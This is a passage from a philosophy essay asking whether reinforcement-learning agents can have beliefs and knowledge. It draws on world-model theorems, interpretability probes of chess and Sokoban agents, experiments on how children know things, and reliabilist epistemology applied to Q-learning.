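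Gₜ = Cₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₁Cₜ₊₂ + γₜ₊₁γₜ₊₂Cₜ₊₃ + …

The general value function is the expected return from a state s if the agent follows π:

v(s) = E[ Gₜ | the state at time t is s, and actions follow π ]

The agent's prediction is an estimate of v(s), and the agent can improve it step by step with an update rule much like that of Q-learning. If C is reward, v is an ordinary value function. But suppose C is 1 on every move, γ is 1 until the agent enters the goal and 0 from then on, and π is "always go right". Then v(s) is the number of moves to the goal, which is 2 from A and 1 from B. A prediction of 2 from A is about the corridor, not reward, so it would stay correct even if the reward for reaching the goal became negative.

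To score a prediction, researchers record the signal for some number of steps, add up its discounted values, and compare the total with the agent's prediction. If the agent predicted 1.6 moves from A and then took 2, its prediction was 0.4 too low. Kearney and Pilarski describe a prediction's truthfulness as how closely it matches the observed return. This gives a clear sense in which the agent's internal numbers can be more or less accurate about the world.

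Truth in the definition of knowledge doesn't come in degrees, though, so someone has to turn the number into a proposition, such as that the goal is between 1.5 and 2.5 moves away. A single observed return can also be a poor test. If every move in the corridor failed half the time, the expected number of moves from B would be 2, yet half of all runs from B would take only one. A correct prediction would then miss on most runs, and only the average over many runs would confirm it. The return also has to come from the policy that the prediction assumes. If the agent turns left to explore, the result is little evidence for or against a prediction that assumed it would always move right.

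None of this settles whether the agent believes its predictions. Kearney and Pilarski mention people with blindsight, who do better than chance on certain visual tasks but don't believe that their reports are accurate. Like Radford's quiz contestant, they give correct answers without seeming to believe them. Kearney and Pilarski then set belief aside and use predictions about a robotic arm to explore truth and justification.

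### What a capable policy must encode

The corridor agent has only one goal, so it has little need to represent the corridor in any other way. An agent that can achieve many different goals may have to represent how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of this claim under these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in.
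- The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every goal with at most n subgoals in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ whose error has this bound, for n greater than 1:

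|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 when n is 100 and about 0.024 when n is 1,000. For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. If P is 0.01 and n is 100, the bound is about 0.015, so the agent need not have learned that the event ever happens.

The proof includes a method for extracting the model without looking inside the agent. Suppose that going right from A works 70% of the time. A researcher gives the agent a goal that it can meet either by succeeding in at most k of its next ten attempts to go right from A or by succeeding in more than k. The agent's first move commits it to one of these options. When k is 6, the chance of at most 6 successes is 35%, so a good agent commits to more than 6. When k is 7, the chance of at most 7 is 62%, so it commits to at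 most 7. The switching point shows that the probability is near 0.7, and longer sequences of attempts locate it more precisely.

The theorem doesn't apply to the corridor agent, which can't receive a new goal. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only has to get the next state right can be optimal even though we can learn nothing about the probabilities from its policy. An agent needs a world model only for goals that take several steps.

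They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave their agents different amounts of training data and repeated the experiment ten times. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the third assumption. The extracted models still had a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals, at about the rate in the theorem.

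The theorem doesn't show that such agents believe what the extracted model contains. Richens and colleagues say that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows, and that it doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. A belief must also be the kind of thing that can be wrong, but the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, which guarantees that the extracted model is roughly true. The theorem would not cover an agent that represented its environment badly wrongly and failed as a result.

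Richens and colleagues also give a version of the theorem for agents whose model of the environment may be wrong. It assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, and the same method then recovers that model, including its mistakes. This is much closer to discovering what an agent believes, but it assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state, provided that δ is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which must then encode probabilities it could never have observed. Cifuentes explains that this happens because the goals are about the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If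 the goals are about observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The theorem therefore shows what an agent of a certain ability must encode, but not how an agent could acquire that ability or whether it knows when it has succeeded.

### Reading a network's internal states

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked inside a trained network for concepts that human chess players use. The network had learned chess only by playing itself. They took the concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a piece is pinned.

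McGrath and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict something from a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output). They fitted probes at each layer and at many points in training, on up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested them on positions not used for fitting. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to the raw board input, and also tried to predict random numbers.

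Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the board. For Stockfish's overall score, the probes reached an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards after 64,000 training steps, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Checkmate threats by the opponent also became easier to predict in later layers, which suggests the network computes the consequences of at least one possible move. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to predict from any layer. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* later taught some of AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters.

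A successful probe is evidence about content, though fairly weak. The board already determines whether there is a threat of mate, so the network only puts that information in a form that a simple formula can use. McGrath and colleagues warn that the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, and that their probes can't show cause and effect. Richens and colleagues add that when researchers choose the concept and train the probe, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe or in both. The comparison with the raw board partly answers this, since a probe that computed the concept by itself should have done equally well there.

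Most importantly for belief, a probe can't show that a state guides action, because a network might carry information that has no effect on its moves. *Represented but Not Used* (2026), which concerns agents built from language models, distinguishes probes, which identify information that a network encodes, from interventions, which test whether that information influences the output.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used both methods on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent was model-free, like the corridor agent, but it had a large network that updated its internal state several times before each move.

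Researchers trained probes on the agent's internal state to predict, for every square on the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate while the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving. In some levels, the agent's internal state first represented a route that wouldn't work and then changed to one that would.

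They then intervened. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' own vectors to the network's activations to make it represent the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level that way. As a control, they did the same with vectors from random probes. The success rates, on 200 levels of each type, were as follows:

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
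| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results varied a lot between the random probes, but the gap is large, especially in the last layer. Richens and colleagues argue that using interventions this way risks circularity, because it assumes that the agent will adapt sensibly when someone changes its internal model. That seems less of a problem here, since Bush and colleagues measured whether the agent adapted, and it could have failed to.

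*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Of the network's 96 channels (layers of numbers laid out like the board), 59 stored the paths that boxes and the agent were going to take. When the researchers erased what these channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels the agent solved dropped by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still produced a drop of 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

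They also found weights that extend a path one square at a time in the direction of the push, and others that stop it at walls. These weights encode part of what happens in Sokoban when the agent acts. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar weights in four other networks they had trained separately.

This agent has a much better claim to beliefs than the corridor agent. Its stored paths guide its moves and can be wrong, as when a route turns out to be blocked. But the paths may be closer to intentions than to beliefs, because they concern what the agent is going to do. The weights that extend the paths are a better candidate for beliefs about the world. If someone changed the game so that boxes slid two squares, the weights would presumably still extend paths by one square, and the plans would fail because the agent represented the game wrongly.

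### Davidson's stricter standard

Donald Davidson would not have considered any of this enough for belief. He argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, because believing something involves understanding that one could be mistaken. He thought a creature could grasp the contrast between truth and error only by interpreting what others say, and concluded that belief requires language.

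Another of Davidson's arguments is about concepts. Norman Malcolm had described a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak, though the cat has slipped up a maple, and he thought it natural to say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson asked whether the dog also believes the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, if the oak happens to be that tree. Nothing the dog does seems to settle this, and Davidson doubted that anything could have a belief about a tree without many general beliefs about trees. The same question arises for the agent in the corridor. "Right leads to reward", "right leads towards the goal" and "right leads to cell B" all fit the entry 0.9 and the agent's behaviour, and the agent has no other states that would favour one over the others.

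Davidson's standard excludes every animal without language, which many philosophers take as a reason to reject it. The argument about the oak is harder to dismiss, but it may show only that the dog's beliefs are less precise than our sentences about them. That argument has less force against the Sokoban agent, because its stored paths distinguish squares, directions and boxes from one another, and interventions on each have different effects.

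Engineers can also build an agent whose beliefs are sentences. *A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning* (Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose internal state is a list of formulas in a logical language. These formulas are its explicit beliefs, and whatever follows from them and some background rules is an implicit belief. The logic separates what is true from what the agent believes, so the agent can have false beliefs.

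One set of experiments used a grid world with a monster called a wumpus, which kills the agent if it enters the monster's cell. The agent can't see the wumpus but can smell it from a neighbouring cell. If the agent notices no smell in the bottom left corner, it adds that to its list of beliefs and can then infer that there is no wumpus in the next cell. A program checks each action against these beliefs and blocks any that the agent doesn't know to be safe. Otherwise the agent learns by a variant of Q-learning, with its list of beliefs as the state. In the experiments, the blocking protected the agent and also led to a better policy.

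These formulas guide action and can be false, and their content is far more definite than that of a number like 0.9. The language has a symbol for belief, so the agent can have beliefs about what other agents believe. Davidson would probably not have been satisfied, because the agent never has to interpret anyone. Engesser and colleagues also define implicit belief in a way that makes the agent implicitly believe that all its current explicit beliefs are true, so it has little grasp of the possibility that it is mistaken.

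But these beliefs come from the agent's observations and from background rules that the researchers supplied, not from reward. The agent still learns only Q-values from reward, though each state is now a list of formulas instead of a cell, as it was for the corridor agent. If this agent learned to go right down the corridor, "going right leads to reward" would not appear on its list unless someone added a way to turn Q-values into formulas.

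## Whether the demand for stated reasons also excludes children

An RL agent that has true beliefs still knows nothing if knowledge requires a justification that the agent can state. But the same requirement applies to people, and young children seem to fail it. This suggests an argument against the requirement, the children objection:

1. Anyone who knows something can state a cogent justification for believing it.
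2. There are many things that young children learn but can't justify in this way.
3. So young children don't know those things (from 1 and 2).
4. But they do know many of those things.
5. So line 1 is false, because together with line 2 it contradicts line 4.

Line 1 is the main premise in the argument for excluding the corridor agent. If children are a counterexample to this premise, the argument fails, although its conclusion might still be true for some other reason.

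A second version of the objection is about learning. If learning something means coming to know it, line 3 implies that young children haven't even learned the things in question. That sounds worse than saying they don't know them, since hardly anyone doubts that two-year-olds learn. But this version is a weaker objection to line 1 than the version about knowledge, because it also depends on that premise about learning. A defender could say, as Scheffler did, that people can learn something without coming to know it.

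Kodelja makes a similar objection in his reply to Bringsjord and his co-authors. He points out that animals don't really learn by their standard either, though almost no one denies that they do. But he doesn't discuss young children, and he is defending a use of the word "learning" rather than a view about justification.

Epistemologists have long made a similar complaint about internalism, that it over-intellectualizes knowledge by expecting ordinary knowers to reflect in ways many of them can't. William Alston thought the mistake came from confusing two levels, since a child can be justified in believing that it is raining without having any view about whether she is justified. Tyler Burge used "entitlement" for a right to rely on perception or memory that the believer need not understand, so children and some animals can have it. Fred Dretske asked what good a further justification would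 do an animal that had inherited a reliable way of forming beliefs and already acted on them. Hilary Kornblith argued that biologists credit animals with knowledge because that knowledge explains their success, as when a plover feigns a broken wing to lead a predator away from its nest.

Most of these philosophers argued against a milder requirement than line 1, namely that believers must have access to their reasons. If they are right, line 1 is false too, and it may be false even if they are wrong.

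Children are also better counterexamples than animals. Davidson's argument that animals lack beliefs doesn't apply to a three-year-old who says there is an egg in the drawer, because she has told us what she believes.

### Asking children how they know

Line 2 is an empirical claim, and psychologists have tested something close to it. Alison Gopnik and Peter Graf (1988) let children aged three, four and five find out what was in a drawer by looking, by being told, or by working it out from a clue. They asked the children how they knew and offered those three answers to choose from, so a child who guessed would be right about a third of the time. The five-year-olds did well, but the three-year-olds had much more trouble, and some who gave the right answer at first got it wrong after a short delay.

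Daniela O'Neill and Gopnik (1991) did a similar experiment with a toy tunnel. Children of the same ages found out what was inside by seeing it, feeling it or hearing about it. Again, the youngest often couldn't say how they had found out, even when they knew what the object was.

Marjorie Taylor, Bonnie Esbensen and Robert Bennett (1994) taught four- and five-year-olds new facts and then asked how long they had known them. Many of the children, especially the four-year-olds, said they had known the facts for a long time. A child who thinks she knew a fact before the lesson can't give the lesson as her reason for believing it.

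These results support line 2 because the tasks were much easier than what line 1 requires. The children only had to name a source, and in the drawer experiment they could pick it from a short list. A child who can't say whether she saw the egg or heard about it is unlikely to be able to give a cogent argument.

But the experiments don't show that young children have no reasons. Chris Pratt and Peter Bryant (1990) found that even three-year-olds could tell that someone who had looked into a box knew what was in it and someone who hadn't looked did not. Emma Whitcombe and Elizabeth Robinson (2000) had children decide whether to keep their own opinion or accept someone else's. The children tended to believe whoever was better informed, but they often couldn't say where their final belief had come from. They seem to have responded to the quality of the evidence without being able to describe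 it.

Age also limits the objection. By five, most children can say "I saw it" or "you told me" about a simple fact they have just learned. If that were enough for line 1, the objection would mainly concern children under about four and older children's knowledge of things they learned long ago. If line 1 requires a rigorous argument, the objection also covers most of what schoolchildren know and much of what adults know.

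### Adults who have forgotten their evidence

Alvin Goldman (1999) described Sally, who read about the health benefits of broccoli in the science section of the New York Times. A year later she still believes broccoli is good for her, but she has forgotten where she read it and has come across no other evidence either way. Goldman thought her belief was still justified and that, if true, it was knowledge.

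Goldman then supposed that Sally had read the same thing in an unreliable tabloid and had forgotten the source. Her present state of mind could be the same, but he thought that her belief would not be justified. He concluded that justification can depend on how a person acquired a belief, even if nothing in her mind now records it.

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman replied for the internalists that Sally may have a vivid sense of remembering the fact and good reason to trust her memory in general, both of which are part of her present mental life. They accept that this makes her belief justified in the tabloid case too. But they hold that she lacks knowledge there because an unreliable source happened to be right, which makes the case more like one of Gettier's.

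This reply also lets Sally give a reason for believing that broccoli is healthy, namely that she seems to remember learning it somewhere and her memory for such things is usually good. That is a respectable argument, though not a strong one, so a defender of line 1 can allow that Sally knows. A three-year-old can't give this argument, because it takes some understanding of memory and how reliable it is. Forgetful adults are therefore a weaker counterexample to line 1 than young children are, but a stronger one to any rule that people must remember their original evidence.

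Such a rule would also exclude the corridor agent, which keeps no record of its trips. Gilbert Harman argued that people sensibly don't keep track of their reasons for every belief, because doing so would clutter the mind. If Sally still knows after forgetting her reasons, the agent's lack of a record can't disqualify it.

Sally still differs from the agent in two ways. She once had evidence that she understood as evidence, while the agent only ever received rewards and new states as inputs to its update rule. The internalists' reply also can't be applied to the agent, because it has no sense of remembering and no view about how reliable its table is.

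Even where forgetting evidence doesn't destroy knowledge, it can keep a learner from correcting mistakes. Suppose an engineer discovers that a faulty sensor produced the reward in the agent's second episode. Leaving that episode out would change the entries for going right after three episodes from 0.45 to 0.225 in cell A and from 0.875 to 0.75 in cell B. But the agent can't make the correction, because it has no record of what the second episode contributed. Sally has the same problem if the newspaper prints a retraction, since she won't realize it concerns her belief about broccoli. This is a good reason to want learners that keep their evidence, but it doesn't show that learners that don't keep it know nothing.

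### Denying that infants know

A defender of line 1 can also accept line 3 and say that young children don't know as much as we suppose. Wilfrid Sellars held such a view, writing in 1956 that to call a state knowledge is to place it in a space of reasons, "of justifying and being able to justify what one says". On his view, a child who says "green" whenever she sees something green doesn't yet know that anything is green. She must also know that when she says "green" in ordinary light, there is usually something green in front of her.

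This seems to make it impossible for a child to start knowing things. To know that her reports are reliable, she would need to know of many past occasions when they were right, and on this view she didn't know at the time that they were. Sellars answered that she only has to know now that they were right. Once she has the concepts, she can remember those occasions as ones when she called a green thing green, though she couldn't have understood them that way when they happened.

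That answer is ingenious, but it relies heavily on memory. Adults remember almost nothing from before the age of three, and the children in Taylor, Esbensen and Bennett's experiments often forgot that they had just been taught something. Few people can remember learning their colours. Sellars could say that a person only needs to know in a general way that she learned colour words as other people do. But then her evidence that she is reliable comes mostly from other people, and it is less clear why she has to have it herself.

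Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, dropped that part of the requirement. He compared a child with a parrot trained to squawk "that's red" in front of red things. The parrot may be as reliable as the child, but it doesn't know that something scarlet is red or that something red isn't green, so it isn't making a claim. Only a creature that makes claims can take part in what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons.

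For Brandom, someone who says that another person knows something takes that person to be committed to a claim and entitled to it, and endorses the claim herself. These correspond to belief, justification and truth. But the knower need not supply the entitlement. In one of his examples, an archaeologist can tell Toltec from Aztec pottery at a glance but doesn't trust her own eye. Her colleagues know how reliable she is, and Brandom thinks they can properly say she knows which pottery it is, even though she would not offer her reliability as a reason.

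Brandom therefore supports line 1 less than he may seem to. He requires a knower to be able to take part in giving reasons, but not to have a reason ready for every belief. He would deny knowledge to infants and parrots because they don't make claims. On his view, though, a three-year-old who has begun to use words properly and has just looked in the drawer might know that there is an egg in it, because her parents vouch that she can be trusted about such things.

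His standard is still hard for an RL agent to meet. *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (2018) aims to develop reinforcement learning by matching its elements with those of Brandom's game. But a similar structure isn't enough, because the corridor agent isn't claiming anything when it outputs "right", and it would make no sense to ask it for a reason. Kearney and Pilarski also draw on Brandom for the view that reliability alone does not make a prediction knowledge.

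Babies come to recognise faces and voices long before they can give reasons, and it would be very odd to say that they haven't learned anything. Someone who accepts line 3 for infants, and so denies that they know anything, will therefore probably have to separate learning from knowledge, but the argument against machine learning depended on linking the two. The philosopher David Hamlyn did link them, and Kodelja reports him as holding that if learning must involve gaining knowledge through experience, then "being conditioned is not a form of learning". That view is consistent, but it is implausible without a theory to support it.

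### Having a reason without stating it

The most natural response to the children objection is to give up line 1 but keep the justification condition. A person can have a justification she cannot state, just as she can have good balance without being able to explain how she stays upright. Alston's distinction between being justified and the activity of justifying leads to this response, as does Conee and Feldman's version of internalism.

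On their view, a child who looks into the drawer has a visual experience of an egg. That experience is a mental state and is evidence that there is an egg there. She believes what it supports, and this is enough to justify her belief. She doesn't need to know the word "evidence" or be able to say five minutes later whether she saw the egg or heard about it.

Other internalists say that a person must also be able to tell by reflection what justifies her belief. The drawer experiments are awkward for this view, because many three-year-olds apparently couldn't do so, even when given the possible answers. These internalists might reply that a child needs access only to her present reason, such as her apparent memory of an egg, and not to where it came from. But even this seems to require that she be able to think about her own memories. Conee and Feldman avoid the problem, because they require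 only that she have the right mental states.

So the children objection works against the demand for stated reasons without refuting internalism. Someone who drops line 1 no longer has to ask whether the corridor agent can produce an argument. But an internalist will still want to know whether the agent has any mental states that could serve as evidence, and facts about children don't settle that.

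A speaker can also state a reason without having one. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist criteria for knowledge but fail internalist ones. Chatbots can produce reasons much more fluently than a three-year-old can. If they fail the internalist criteria anyway, being able to state reasons is not sufficient for justification, and the case of the child suggests that it isn't necessary either.

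Ernest Sosa offers a compromise by distinguishing animal knowledge from reflective knowledge. A person has animal knowledge when her belief is correct because of her own competence, and reflective knowledge when she has also competently judged that belief. Anneborg (2020), in *Computing Machinery and Knowledge*, applies this distinction to a self-driving car. The car has learned to drive, can use its sensors to check its own condition, and can adapt to different traffic and weather. Anneborg concludes that it has animal knowledge. But it lacks reflective knowledge because it doesn't ask itself, as a person might, whether it would be better not to drive tonight.

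This fits the children in the drawer experiments well, since the three-year-olds knew what was in the drawer and the five-year-olds had begun to know how they knew. It fits the car less well, because driving safely looks like knowledge-how, and Anneborg doesn't identify a proposition that the car believes. He also suggests that what the car lacks may be consciousness. But a three-year-old is conscious and still has trouble reflecting on how she knows something, so even if reflective knowledge requires consciousness, something else has to develop as well.

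### Reasons that come later

Another reply treats the young child as an apprentice. Adults say she knows there is an egg in the drawer because they are already bringing her into the practice of giving reasons. They ask her "how do you know?" long before she can answer properly, and correct her when she gets it wrong. By five or six she can give simple reasons, and a few years later good ones. On this account, line 1 describes mature knowledge, and we extend the word to children as a courtesy or an encouragement.

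This is partly right, since adults often talk to children as though they understood more than they do. But it doesn't explain why we rely on what a child tells us. If a three-year-old says that her brother is in the garden, and she has just seen him there, her father will go and look there. He does this because she is in a position to tell him where her brother is, not because she will be able to justify such statements when she is older. If she had an illness that would prevent her from ever learning to give reasons, he would have just as much reason to look there.

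The reply helps an RL agent even less. More training would not lead the corridor agent to give reasons, because it would only bring the agent's numbers closer to their limits. Engineers could add a part that produced explanations, but the result would be a different system that needed a separate assessment.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu don't directly answer the objection about children, but the longer *Learning Ex Nihilo* calls children "the greatest ex nihilo learners of all" in a passage about how analogies help them build up their knowledge of the world. So they clearly think that children learn something. Elsewhere in the paper, they suspect that this kind of learning gets into "high gear" only once children can use prior knowledge whose representation requires first-order logic and basic modal logic, which they use for beliefs about beliefs.

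The age at which this happens depends on what counts as handling such content. At about four, children usually begin to pass tests of whether they understand other people's false beliefs, and at roughly the same age they get better at saying how they know things. But Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say that their account fits well with Piaget, who thought that the ability to reason formally developed at around eleven or twelve. Their example of what "very young students" can do is a middle-school pupil who notices that several even numbers are each the sum of two primes, and guesses that this is true of every even number greater than 2.

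Children must learn in a lower gear before they reach high gear, and it is hard to see how a two-year-old in that lower gear could meet the paper's definition of knowledge. Perhaps she reasons by analogy without being able to say so, and her justification counts as expressible because a logician could write it out for her. She would then have knowledge, but the corridor agent's justification would also be expressible, because an engineer could write it out. Or perhaps learning in the lower gear isn't genuine learning, but then it would be odd to call children the greatest learners.

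The paper's rule that an agent knows what it perceives excludes fewer children. It has no minimum age, so it implies that a three-year-old who sees the egg knows it is there, whether or not she can say how she found out. But the rule doesn't cover children who heard about the egg or worked out from a clue that it was there, and they seem to know it just as well.

### What a child has that an agent may lack

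The children objection gives us good reason to reject line 1, but it does not show that any RL agent knows anything, because an agent may still fail some other requirement for knowledge. To extend the argument from children to agents, we would have to show that an agent resembles a child in whatever does matter for knowledge.

*Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021) compares artificial agents to babies. It describes a baby who gradually notices regularities, such as getting picked up when she cries and feeling full when she drinks. It suggests that an agent with the right way of representing things might come to understand its world in the same way, by continually extending its predictions about what its actions will lead to. This is a proposal for how to build such an agent, so it doesn't show that existing agents are like babies.

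*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) describes reinforcement learning as a natural way to model how children learn to solve problems, but stresses that most RL agents would learn nothing without an external reward, while children can set their own goals. If the corridor agent received a reward of 0 for entering the goal, every entry in its table would stay at 0, and after a thousand trips it would have learned nothing about where the corridor leads. A child would remember the way after walking down an empty corridor a few times.

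Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, discuss older experiments that show how early this begins. When researchers tied a ribbon from a mobile to a baby's foot, babies as young as three months learned to kick to move it. In similar experiments, babies kept acting after they had stopped watching the result, except for a brief glance to check that it still worked. In a more recent study, babies alternated between kicking and keeping still. A baby who only wanted to see the mobile move would have no reason to stop kicking, but keeping still shows whether the kicking is what moves it.

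Two-year-olds can use what they see other people do. In one experiment, toddlers watched a hand push a toy car against one block, which made a light come on, and against another, which did nothing. When asked to turn on the light, they pushed the car against the right block. If the car had moved by itself, they looked expectantly towards the light but didn't push the car. They had apparently learned that one event followed the other without treating it as something they could bring about. These children are much too young to explain what they learned, so if it counts as knowledge, it is a good counterexample to line 1.

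In the 2025 study, Yiu and colleagues showed older children (80 of them, aged five to ten) and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another, which could be a different size. Each machine had a big, a medium and a small slot. One machine produced the same size of star whichever slot was used, another produced sizes at random, and the third produced a star whose size matched the slot.

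The researchers were interested in empowerment, which is a measure of how much an agent's actions determine what happens. Formally, it depends on the mutual information between an action A and its outcome O:

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

Here H(O) is how uncertain the outcome is in advance, and H(O | A) is how uncertain it remains once we know the action. Suppose someone uses the three slots equally often. For the third machine, the outcome has three equally likely values and the slot determines which one occurs, so the mutual information is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. For the random machine it is 0, because knowing the slot doesn't help predict the outcome. It is also 0 for the machine that always produces the same size, because its outcome was never uncertain.

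After watching the machines, the participants had to produce new things with them, including hats of different sizes and light bulbs of different brightness. A second study, with 66 children aged five to ten and 60 adults, used two machines. One controlled the size of the star but made its brightness random, and the other did the reverse. The share of correct choices was as follows:

| Task | Children | Adults | By guessing |
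| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra small star (first study) | 46% | 81% | 33% |
| Bright bulb, when only one slot was right (first study) | 58% | 70% | 8% |
| Dim bulb (first study) | 48% | 69% | 17% |
| Extra large star (second study) | 45% | 63% | 13% |
| Extra bright star (second study) | 42% | 70% | 13% |

The children did much worse than the adults, but better than chance on every task. Their result with the light bulbs is the most impressive, because they had seen the first study's machines change only the size of stars. They had to guess that a machine that gave control over size would give similar control over brightness.

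This supports the view that children learn causal relations that they can apply to new cases, which the corridor agent can't do. If someone added a third cell to the corridor, the agent's entries for that cell would start at 0. The study provides less evidence about line 1, because children aged five to ten can often give reasons and the main tests measured what they did, not how well they could explain it.

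The comparison with reinforcement learning also has limits. Yiu and colleagues didn't test any RL agents on the machines, so the contrast is based on how standard algorithms work. They argue that classic RL agents learn about their environment only to get more reward later, while children want to find out how things work. This fairly describes the corridor agent. But their claim that even model-based RL uses a model imposed from outside is too strong. R-Max, for example, uses its own experience to fill in its table of where each action leads.

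Engineers can also add curiosity. As Yiu and colleagues explain, researchers have built RL agents that receive an internal reward for novelty or for gaining information. These agents explore better, but random noise can trap them. For example, an agent may keep watching static on a television because it never learns to predict it. Rewarding empowerment avoids this, because the agent gets no reward for outcomes it can't control. Randomness can appeal to children too. When they chose a machine to work with, 49% took the one that was both varied and controllable, but when they chose one to play with, only 31% did, and their choices were spread about evenly over all three machines.

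Curiosity affects what someone finds out more than whether she knows it. A bored pupil who learns that Vienna is the capital of Austria knows it as well as a keen one. But a curious learner often ends up with better evidence. The baby who keeps still for a while finds out what happens without kicking, whereas the corridor agent never tries going left. Its experience supports the belief that going right leads to reward, but gives it no basis for thinking that going right is better than going left. With a suitable reward for exploring, it would try both directions and could correct its entries for going left.

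Perceptual experience is a more serious difference. When a child looks into the drawer, she presumably has a conscious experience of seeing the egg, and for internalists such as Conee and Feldman that experience can justify her belief. The corridor agent receives an observation that identifies cell A, but nothing in the update rule suggests that it experiences anything. A more complex agent might have other beliefs as evidence, but those beliefs would need support too, which a child can ultimately get from what she sees and feels. If justification has to start from experience, an agent without any has no justified beliefs, however well it performs. A reliabilist would ask how often the agent's training produces true beliefs, and would not require experience.

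## Whether reliable training can justify a belief without stated reasons

Reliabilism is the most promising theory for anyone who thinks an RL agent can have justified beliefs, because it requires neither stated reasons nor conscious experience. Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?" set out the standard version.

### Training as the process that produces the belief

Goldman wanted to explain justification without using notions such as evidence or reasonableness, which he thought were too close to justification to explain it. He observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization produce unjustified beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified ones. He thought this was because processes in the first group often produce false beliefs, while those in the second mostly produce true ones. He concluded that a belief is justified if it comes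 from a reliable process, meaning one that produces a high proportion of true beliefs. Goldman left the proportion vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts it well above one half but not necessarily at 100%.

In the corridor, the process is training and the result is an estimate. It is doubtful whether this agent has beliefs, but suppose its estimates count as beliefs, or at least that it believes going right from A leads to reward. The reliabilist then has to find out how often this kind of training produces true beliefs.

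Goldman had a separate principle for beliefs that come from other beliefs, since good reasoning from false premises can lead to a false conclusion. He required the inputs to be justified and the reasoning to be conditionally reliable, meaning it usually gives true results when its inputs are true. This principle applies to Q-learning, which calculates some estimates from others. The entry for going right from B depends only on the reward for entering the goal, but the entry for going right from A depends on B's entry. In the first episode, the agent updated A's entry from B's starting value of 0, which no experience supported. From the second episode onwards, it used a value that came from reaching the goal. On Goldman's theory, then, justification would spread backwards from the goal as the values do.

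The answer also depends on which belief we ask about. This agent never tries going left, so its training can be a reliable way to learn whether going right leads to reward but an unreliable way to learn whether going right is best.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Q-learning comes with a mathematical guarantee, which might seem to settle the question of reliability. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the theorem, the environment has finitely many states and actions, its rewards are bounded, and training meets these conditions:

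- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often;
- for each state s and action a, the step sizes have an infinite sum, Σ αₜ(s, a) = ∞; and
- the squares of those step sizes have a finite sum, Σ αₜ(s, a)² < ∞.

Then, with probability 1, every entry Qₜ(s, a) converges to the correct value Q\*(s, a).

The infinite sum ensures that the agent can correct any starting value, however wrong. If the step sizes shrank too quickly, the entry could stop changing before it reached the correct value. The finite sum of squares makes the steps shrink fast enough for random variation to average out. Suppose the goal gave a reward of 1 on half of all arrivals and 0 on the rest, so that the correct value for going right from B was 0.5. With a fixed step size of 0.5, the entry would be at least 0.5 after every reward of 1 and at most 0.5 after every reward of 0, and it would never settle. Step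 sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that if we add up only the steps at which the agent tries a given action in a given state, the infinite sum already requires the agent to try that action there infinitely often.

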